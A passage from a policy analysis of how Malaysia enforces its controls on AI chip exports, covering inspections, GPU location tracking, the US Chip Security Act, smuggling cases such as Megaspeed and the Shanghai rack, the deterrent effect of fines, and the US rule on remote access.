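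Tom's Hardware noted, according to The Vanguard USA, that Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. If operators had to report only a count, a data centre could send some of its H100s abroad, replace them with weaker chips that are also controlled, and still report 8,000 GPUs in both January and June.

The duty may also fall on the wrong company. Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. In this arrangement, called colocation, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant owns the servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity, and that most data-centre operators have confidentiality agreements with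 their clients. The law could avoid part of this problem by requiring the owner of the GPUs to declare them and the operator only to name its tenants and the space each rents.

Tan proposes a secure reporting system that would let officials identify the affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information. This seems sensible, since a list of customers and GPU counts would be useful to a competitor, and officials can trace a server without publishing it. A statute can also override a confidentiality clause in a private contract. However, the report of Johari's speech on 1 December mentions putting customer records in "the public registry". If he meant a register that anyone can read, operators will have good reason to object. Malaysia could limit access to a few officials at MITI and customs, publish only national totals and punish leaks.

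### Electricity data and inspections

Electricity data, which the operator or the power company would supply, can expose only large discrepancies. At 700 watts each, the GPUs in 1,000 eight-GPU H100 servers can draw 5.6 megawatts, not counting other equipment and cooling. If a site reports that many servers but uses one megawatt for months, officials should ask where the servers are. But if someone removes 40 of the 1,000, the GPUs' maximum demand falls by only 224 kilowatts, and a week of lighter use could reduce the site's power draw by as much. Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to count a site's accelerators from its power consumption alone.

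Inspectors can check the machines in person, but this works only if the owner has no time to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on a US bill, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment. A company with missing servers would instead put substitutes in their place. US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers set up dummy servers in a warehouse and moved labels from one machine to another, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

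Malaysian inspectors could make this harder by visiting several sites on the same day, asking the operator to switch the servers on, and reading the GPUs' serial numbers electronically instead of relying on labels. Nvidia also does its own checks at customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce its requirements or what happens to a customer who doesn't comply.

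### Chips that report their location

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers check the identity and approximate location of their GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) described it that month mainly as a way to monitor the health of large groups of GPUs. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reports that it has no "kill switch" for disabling a chip remotely.

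On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify their chips for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not given a starting date or listed the models covered.

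The system uses data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay is informative because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply has to make the journey in both directions, so:

Maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

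If a GPU responds to a trusted server in Johor within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Johor. A slow response is harder to interpret because a busy network also causes delays.

This kind of check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Johor from China, but not Johor Bahru from northern Singapore, across a narrow strait, even though moving a server across that strait may require a Malaysian permit.

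Older chips are a bigger problem. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports from the GPU, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on earlier chips such as the H100 and H200. A well-resourced smuggler might also make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and a chip that is switched off sends no report, whether it is being repaired or shipped to Shenzhen. The new requirement also does not cover trading firms that buy servers only to resell them. Malaysia could ask the neoclouds that are covered for the same reports they prepare for BIS.

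### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Senate then included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the measure in the final bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

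The March text of the bill, quoted by Rehman, would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. A June amendment text published by the U.S. House of Representatives has the same deadline. If the president signs the bill this month, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. Companies would also have to report to BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations.

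The Secretary could accept regular audits at the buyer's site, or a company's certification that it still has all its chips, instead of requiring a mechanism inside the chip. This flexibility would help with H100s, but it could leave Malaysia with little more than signed statements. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so BIS would probably depend on companies for most of the checks.

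The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could track chips. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports that claim for its newer chips, though it does not settle whether a determined smuggler could deceive the software.

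An early draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of the location and current end user of every controlled chip abroad. Rehman notes that the March text also makes this record optional. Malaysia might benefit most from this less prominent part of the bill. The record would contain much of what Johari has asked for, but the early draft has no provision for sharing it with host governments.

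### Forty missing servers

Suppose Malaysia sets up a register of serial numbers, and importers register 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s, over two years. MITI issues export permits for 20 of them, which leave the country. Inspectors then visit every registered site on the same day and find 940 of the other 980.

1,000 − 20 − 940 = 40 missing servers

At this point officials know that their records for 40 machines, with 320 H100s between them, do not match what is in the racks. They do not know that anyone has smuggled them. A few weeks of telephone calls and site visits might produce these results:

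| What investigators find | Servers | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sold them to another Malaysian company and did not update the register | 14 | The duty to update the register; US law, if the sale needed a licence |
| The owner returned them to the maker in California without a Malaysian permit | 6 | Malaysia's permit rule, on MITI's broad reading |
| The importer entered the same servers twice | 5 | None, if it was an honest mistake |
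| Nobody can explain where they are | 15 | Unknown |

Even the last 15 chips might still be in Malaysia, stolen or broken up for parts. But investigators now have their serial numbers and the names of their last declared owners. If one tenant with an empty hall imported 13 of them, investigators have good reason to examine its bank records and shipping bookings. Poor record-keeping is more likely if the 15 belong to a dozen operators.

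A prosecutor could not charge the tenant with illegal export on this evidence alone, because it does not show that the servers left Malaysia. Under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the prosecutor would also have to deal with the weapons condition. A register law could create a simpler offence of failing to account for a controlled server. The owner would have to produce the server, an export permit for it, or proof that it was sold, stolen or destroyed. The penalty would need to be lower than for smuggling, because an owner could commit this offence through carelessness.

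Inspectors could detect missing servers without counting them all. If they chose 100 of the 980 remaining serial numbers at random and asked to see those servers, they would expect about four to be missing and would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Finding one would justify a full count. The calculation assumes that owners cannot substitute other machines, so inspectors would need to arrive unannounced and check the GPUs' own serial numbers.

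Officials can't be certain about the other 960 servers either. If inspectors read only the outside labels, some of the 940 could be cases without their GPUs. A buyer abroad could have resold some of the 20 that left with permits. A server that entered and left Malaysia under a false description would not be among the original 1,000. Officials could find it by comparing the register with suppliers' shipping records, so they would still need the buyer list after Malaysia had its own register.

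## Enforcement so far: cases, penalties and displacement

Malaysian officials have no register they could use to count missing servers, so the best estimates of diversion come from researchers who piece together court papers, press investigations and trade statistics.

### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the fullest estimate of how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the 8-bit computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely.

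Epoch makes two estimates and blends them. For the first, it adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, discounts them for false or overstated claims, and scales up the total to allow for cases nobody noticed. This gives a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. This gives 700,000.

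The weakest input is the share of diversion that has come to light. Epoch's median assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be far higher if the share were 10% and far lower if it were 80%. The first estimate also depends heavily on the alleged Super Micro and Megaspeed diversions, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list. No court has ruled on either case, and Epoch allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

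The think tank CNAS (2025) put the total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's median for that year is similar, at 169,000, but Epoch modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS work, so the two estimates are not independent.

For Malaysia alone, the best evidence of smuggling is a gap in trade statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is plausible because selling the chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to misdescribe them than exporters in Malaysia do.

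Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where a product originated, while exporting countries record where they believe it is going. A server built in Penang and sold through Singapore can therefore count as Malaysian in China's figures without appearing in Malaysia's exports to China. Goods in transit may not enter Malaysia's export figures at all. More than three-quarters of the two-year period came before the permit took effect, so the gap mostly measures the problem Malaysia was trying to solve.

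### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs has announced two large seizures since then. On 5 June 2026, officers inspecting a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers worth RM52.9 million, which the sender had declared as "computer components", according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). On 15 October, they found another 30 servers in the same zone, worth RM49.5 million and declared as electronic components. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that customs suspects the same syndicate of both attempts and links it to at least five cases, worth more than RM100 million in total. The two seizures alone total RM102.4 million, so the other cases may have been much smaller.

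Both shipments had come from abroad and were bound for another Asian country. Officials would not name the origin or destination of the October shipment, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The permit's coverage of transit and transhipment has proved useful, because a permit that covered only exports of goods already in Malaysia might have missed both shipments.

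The permit rule's contribution is harder to judge. Giving customs false information is an offence in Malaysia anyway, so officers might have held the crates for that alone. But without the permit rule, the sender might not have lied. The airport's customs director cited the need for a permit when he described the June shipment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

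Customs is investigating the June case under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all provision with the weapons condition. A charge of false declaration would be easier to prove because the contents of the crates do not match the paperwork. Officers have called in a Malaysian company involved in each shipment to help with inquiries. By 5 December 2026 Malaysia had announced no prosecution in either case, and there were no reports of a conviction under the chip directive.

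MITI also does not appear to have published how many chip permits it has granted or refused. A low number of applications could mean that few data centres export servers or that most exporters ignore the rule. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, came closest to an official answer in November, when he said the country had not approved the shipments then in question, The Straits Times reported. He did not say whether MITI had refused an application or never received one.

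### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre had installed a GB300 NVL72, a single rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and weighs more than a tonne. Three days later its maker, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, said that the serial numbers matched equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, but if it passed through a Malaysian port, customs officers missed it.

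The sale itself seems to have been lawful. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte shipped the rack as a sample unit, with all the export permits it needed and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. If the customer broke that agreement after delivery, Gigabyte says it will stop supplying them, but it believes it had already sent them further small shipments.

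If the rack left Malaysia, it left after the permit requirement took effect. It could have left under a false description, or the owner could have sent it openly and argued that the weapons condition did not apply. Neither Malaysia nor Gigabyte has said publicly which documents accompanied it, and no government has announced charges over it. The serial numbers identify the rack's first buyer but not who sent it to China.

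Bloomberg traced the rack through serial numbers in Chinese documents, and inspections played no part in the discovery. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that financing records listed the rack as security for a $14 million loan. A buyer who paid cash might have left no such record.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Bloomberg linked the Shanghai data centre to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025, before the rack was delivered. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

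Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and brings in its own servers. It bought at least $4.8 billion of hardware containing Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in Malaysiakini's *Dakwaan M'sia pintas sekatan cip Nvidia ke China*. Some of the machines allegedly went to China later.

The most specific evidence is Bloomberg's finding, quoted by Epoch, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not checked.

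The technology news site The Information has alleged that a network including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this. The 240,000 figure is well above Bloomberg's count of 136,000 GPUs, so if both are right, many of the chips must have come from other buyers or later imports. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

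In late November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, on the Entity List. BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to US security or foreign policy interests. This is a much lower standard than proof of a crime, so a listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Malaysia's government still responded quickly, promising to tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the listed firms. Malaysia had taken no comparable action against the company under its own permit rules.

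Malaysian officials' statements about whether they were investigating Speedmatrix changed over several days. On 10 November Johari, the trade minister, said that the company was not under investigation. Two days later, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, he said he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the GPUs for its own data centres. On 13 November his ministry, MITI, announced that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, and that it had "never cleared" the company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

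The following day the home minister revealed that police had been investigating alleged chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, three months before the permit existed. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that the investigation is led by MITI and involves the central bank, the tax authority, customs and the communications regulator. The minister did not say whether it covers Speedmatrix or what the police have found.

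### Prosecutions in the United States and Singapore

US prosecutors have brought much larger cases than any Malaysian authority has. The table draws on Epoch's list of cases, Outlook India, The Straits Times' report on the June seizure and The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

| Defendants | Accusation | Stage | Known shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People linked to the server maker Super Micro | Diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China | Charged, March 2026 | $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, according to the indictment |
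| Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer | Conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore | Charged, October 2026 | 27 servers worth $7.6 million went to a Chinese buyer through Kuala Lumpur, according to the indictment |
| Two Chinese nationals with a company in California | Illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, using freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore | Charged, August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s in Epoch's list |
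| Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu | Exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 | About 1,776 chips reached China, according to Epoch's account of the plea deal |

Hao Global's case is the only one in the table with an admission of guilt. It also shows that the value of a scheme is a poor guide to how many chips arrived. Other cases in Epoch's list imply a price of about $25,000 per chip. At that price, the scheme's $160 million would have bought 6,400 chips, more than three times the number that reached China.

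These cases are weak evidence of how well Malaysia's permit works, because most of the shipments with known dates came before it. Hao Global's scheme ended in May 2025, and the $510 million in shipments described in the Super Micro indictment had reached China by then. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the front company "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it ordered. A host-country inspector could have noticed this by visiting the company and asking to see its data hall, without knowing any US law.

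Police in Singapore have charged four people and four companies with fraud over claims that Singapore firms would be the end users of servers from Dell, Super Micro and other suppliers.

### Evidence that stays in one country

When servers pass through several countries, each government has only part of the evidence. Singapore has the companies' declarations about where servers were going. Malaysia has its customs records and can send inspectors to data centres. The United States can compel American suppliers to hand over sales records.

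Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said officials learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company, because it wanted to check servers Megaspeed had received. Singapore then asked for help with Megaspeed's declarations about server movements. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Singapore got very little information from Super Micro and told US officials about the difficulty. In April 2026 Singapore's home affairs minister told Parliament that the United States had not approached his government to share information about Singapore links in the Super Micro case (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

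Teo declined to speculate about US motives and acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. For instance, prosecutors with an open case may fear that a leak would warn suspects. But the delay hurts the host country, since servers can move and companies can close in the meantime.

Malaysia's position is less clear. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, according to The Straits Times. The next day, the home minister said that the US allegations had reached the police through MITI. Both statements can be true, because passing on an allegation is different from formally asking another government to collect evidence for a court. The lack of a request may explain why Malaysia had not gathered evidence for a foreign prosecution, but not why its own police investigation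 had produced no public result after 19 months.

Investigators in Singapore and Malaysia could help each other a great deal. Singapore police want to know whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia later went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. Malaysian inspectors could look for the servers by serial number, and Malaysia could use Singapore's declarations to decide which shipments to check.

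Johari was more cautious on 18 November, when Malaysiakini quoted him as saying he had not yet seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips. He wanted to examine shipping manifests before accusing anyone. That is fair to the companies, but a smuggler's manifest would probably list computer components, as the paperwork at the airport did. Investigators need serial numbers from suppliers or from machines in China to know which manifests are false.

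The permit could also make it easier for Malaysia to help with foreign prosecutions. Many governments will gather evidence for a foreign prosecution only if the conduct would also be a crime at home. Before July 2025, sending an AI server from Malaysia to an ordinary Chinese company was usually legal under Malaysian law. The permit gives Malaysia a matching offence, although a suspect could still argue that the offences don't match because of the weapons condition.

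### Whether the fine deters

A company that knowingly breaks the notice rule can be fined up to RM20 million, or about $4.9 million at the exchange rate of late October 2026. Comparing the fine with the profit on a single rack helps show whether it is enough to deter violations.

The price of the Shanghai rack is not public, and the $14 million loan can't be used to estimate it because other assets may also have secured the loan. The servers that customs seized in October allow a rough estimate. They were worth RM1.65 million (about $404,000) each. If each had eight GPUs, that is about $50,000 per GPU, or $3.6 million for 72 GPUs. Analysts have generally put the price of such racks at $3 million to $4 million.

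Resale markups vary widely. In Epoch's list, one smuggler bought chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Another paid about $50 million and sold for $103 million. Epoch gives a typical resale price of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

A smuggler who gets through earns the margin. One whom customs catches at the port loses the rack and may also have to pay the fine. If *p* is the chance of getting caught:

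Expected profit = (1 − *p*) × margin − *p* × (cost of goods + fine)

The table gives the result in millions of dollars, assuming that a court always imposes the maximum fine.

| Shipment and margin | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 25% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack, 28% | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| One rack, 50% | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| One rack, 100% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −2.5 |
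| Ten racks, 50% | 15.1 | 12.1 | 3.3 | −11.5 |

At a 50% margin, smuggling one rack stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 17%. For ten racks in one shipment, the threshold is about 31%, because the fine stays the same while the profit grows. Prosecutors could narrow this difference by treating each shipment as a separate offence, but a smuggler could respond by sending fewer, larger shipments. US law avoids the problem by allowing civil penalties of up to twice the transaction's value.

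The chance of seizure is probably much lower than any of these figures. Epoch's 25% estimates the share of diversion that journalists and officials eventually discover, often after the chips have arrived. The two airport seizures were worth about $25 million. The gap in the trade statistics for 2024 and 2025 averaged $1.6 billion a year, so if smuggling continued at that rate in 2026, customs intercepted less than 2% of it. This comparison is crude because the periods differ and part of the gap may not be smuggling, but even at five times that seizure rate, smuggling would be profitable at every margin in the table.

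If the authorities discover a shipment only after the sale, as with the Shanghai rack, the smuggler keeps the money and risks only the fine. At a 50% margin, the profit on three racks would exceed the maximum fine, even if the court were certain to impose it. A shell company might not pay the fine at all. The people who run such a company are likely to worry more about losing unsold servers and facing up to 10 years in prison than about the fine.

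The fine is a much stronger deterrent for a freight forwarder, which earns a fee but no resale profit. A 0.4% chance of a $4.9 million fine is an expected loss of about $20,000, enough to cancel out a $20,000 fee. MITI's decision to address forwarders directly therefore seems sensible. A forwarder with a legitimate business has a strong reason to ask what is in the crate if it believes prosecutors will use the law.

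### Whether smugglers have moved to other hosts

A permit requirement in one country might shift smuggling to its neighbours. If that happened after Malaysia's requirement began in July 2025, China's unexplained server imports from Malaysia should have fallen while those from countries without chip permits rose. Epoch's published total combines 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show a change in mid-2025.

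Shipment records have a similar weakness. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, so smugglers were already using several countries. But one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware). C4ADS appears to have included that trade in its total, in which case about 65% of the value moved in one day, four months before the permit.

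Sales of new servers are also a poor test of whether the permit discouraged smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Buyers were building data centres and stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. A fall in sales after July could be due to the permit or only to the end of this rush.

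The individual cases do not clearly show trade moving from Malaysia to other countries either. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from 2024 to 2026, so it started before Malaysia required a permit. Unconfirmed reports in May 2026 about firms in Thailand would fit displacement, but they could equally describe an older trade that had only just become public. The syndicate at Kuala Lumpur airport was still sending servers through Malaysia 15 months after the permit requirement took effect, so at least some smugglers evidently preferred making a false declaration to finding a new route.

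Researchers could better test for displacement by comparing each host's monthly trade gap with grey-market prices in China. If the permit made smuggling harder overall, prices there should have risen relative to what lawful buyers paid elsewhere. If smugglers changed routes at little cost, prices should have stayed about the same. The test would still have to account for other events in 2025, including the US ban on Nvidia's H20 from April to July, which sent more Chinese buyers to the grey market.

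### Lessons from goods bound for Russia

Controls on re-exports to Russia have a longer record. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned sales of microelectronics and many other goods to Russia, and traders began routing goods through nearby countries. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, 2023) used monthly trade data and found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, especially for sanctioned goods. The increase was small compared with the fall in direct sales to Russia, so the new routes replaced only part of the lost trade.

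Several countries on these routes then introduced their own controls. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned Western goods to Russia in March 2023, and Kazakhstan began tracking goods electronically the following month. The UAE assured Western governments that it would restrict re-exports of the most sensitive items.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), a study by the Kyiv-based KSE Institute and an international group of sanctions experts, estimates that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", the items most useful for weapons, were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Much of this trade went through China and Hong Kong, which did not intend to stop it. Turkey and the UAE also remained important routes.

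Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. In December 2023 the United States had threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and Turkish banks became reluctant to process Russian payments of any kind. The threat worked because a bank could lose access to the dollar over one customer, but it also disrupted trade in harmless goods. Turkey's transit ban is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall, since it had been in force for most of the intervening year.

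Kazakhstan is in a customs union with Russia, so its officials have no ordinary customs border there at which to stop lorries and must rely heavily on documents. Turkey could program its customs computers to reject a transit declaration, but that does not catch goods declared under a false code. The UAE has large free zones, where goods can change owners several times before they leave. Malaysia has customs officers at its ports and airports, but free zones and false declarations cause much the same problems there as in the UAE and Turkey.

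AI servers should be easier to control than the goods Russia sought, because a handful of companies build them and give each one a serial number. Many components in Russian missiles are ordinary chips that cost a few dollars and come from a large number of distributors. But an AI server is valuable enough that smugglers can pay for several extra flights and a new shell company for each sale.

The politics are also harder because dozens of governments joined the sanctions on Russia, while the United States set the AI chip thresholds alone. Threatening banks would be far riskier. China accounted for 17.7% of Malaysia's trade in 2025, according to Malaysiakini, and nervous banks could delay payments for palm oil as well as servers. The Entity List is a more precise threat, but it works mainly against data centres.

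## Rented computing power, which crosses no border

A Chinese company can use servers in Johor without smuggling them out. It rents GPUs from a data centre, sends in its training data, trains a model and downloads it. Malaysia's permit does not apply, because the chips stay in the data centre. The directive's annex lists chips, boards and computers, but has no code for computing time or trained models. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* recounts a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation into Chinese engineers who carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models there on restricted US chips.

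US law was almost as permissive until November 2026. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In May 2025 BIS warned about training AI models for Chinese companies but did not restrict ordinary commercial renting. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated such training as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses and could add foreign companies that did it to the Entity List.

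BIS could also have restricted renting by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that BIS had not historically done so. Such conditions would have achieved little in Malaysia anyway, because most sales there needed no US licence.

### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that people in the industry estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so nobody can check this against official figures. The bank Natixis reached a similar result from known owners and tenants, putting the China-linked share at more than 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand and around 15% in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. For those three countries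 and Indonesia together, its base case was 32%, rising to 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These percentages include data centres with few AI chips, and "China-linked" can mean a Chinese owner with customers from elsewhere.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October 2026 that Southeast Asia would host roughly three-quarters of China's overseas AI computing by the end of the year, The Thaiger reported. Natixis, citing the same institute, puts the region's share of China's overseas rental demand at about two-thirds. The figures may differ because the first counts installed chips and the second measures demand, but both make Southeast Asia by far the most important location.

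The institute expects the rented total to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That would raise the rented share of China's AI computing power from about 22% to 32%.

Other estimates vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argued in May that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power, which would make rented chips about 38% of the total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at roughly a fifth in November, down from its estimate of more than a third in April. The change came from a new model of China's computing supply, so it does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

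ChinaTalk also calculates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than domestic chips do. It describes these numbers as illustrative, but its site-level evidence is more concrete. Three data centres in Johor, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and a Malaysian regulator could visit all three in a day.

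### What section 744.24 covers

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. BIS described its purpose as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments (BIS (2026)). The section regulates the hardware according to how a data centre uses it. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips or servers if it knows they are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for restricted-country companies. The data centre can be in any foreign country, and the section has no exemption for American-owned operators abroad.

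Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the chips that those companies can use. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent out 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold, but not 758. Newer hardware reaches it sooner:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
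| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 chips that score 60,000 each | 4,320,000 | 3 |

The last row approximates a GB300 NVL72, the model found in Shanghai. If each GPU performs about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, its TPP is 15,000 × 4, or 60,000. Two full racks would then stay below the threshold, and adding a third would exceed it.

This limit is low for data centres, whose size is measured in megawatts. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, while half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity is 700 megawatts. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer order more than twice as much computing power without a licence. Natixis believes the new threshold would catch almost any AI data centre that serves Chinese firms.

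BIS adds up capacity across data centres that share resources or workloads as a unified whole, even if only a digital network connects them. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

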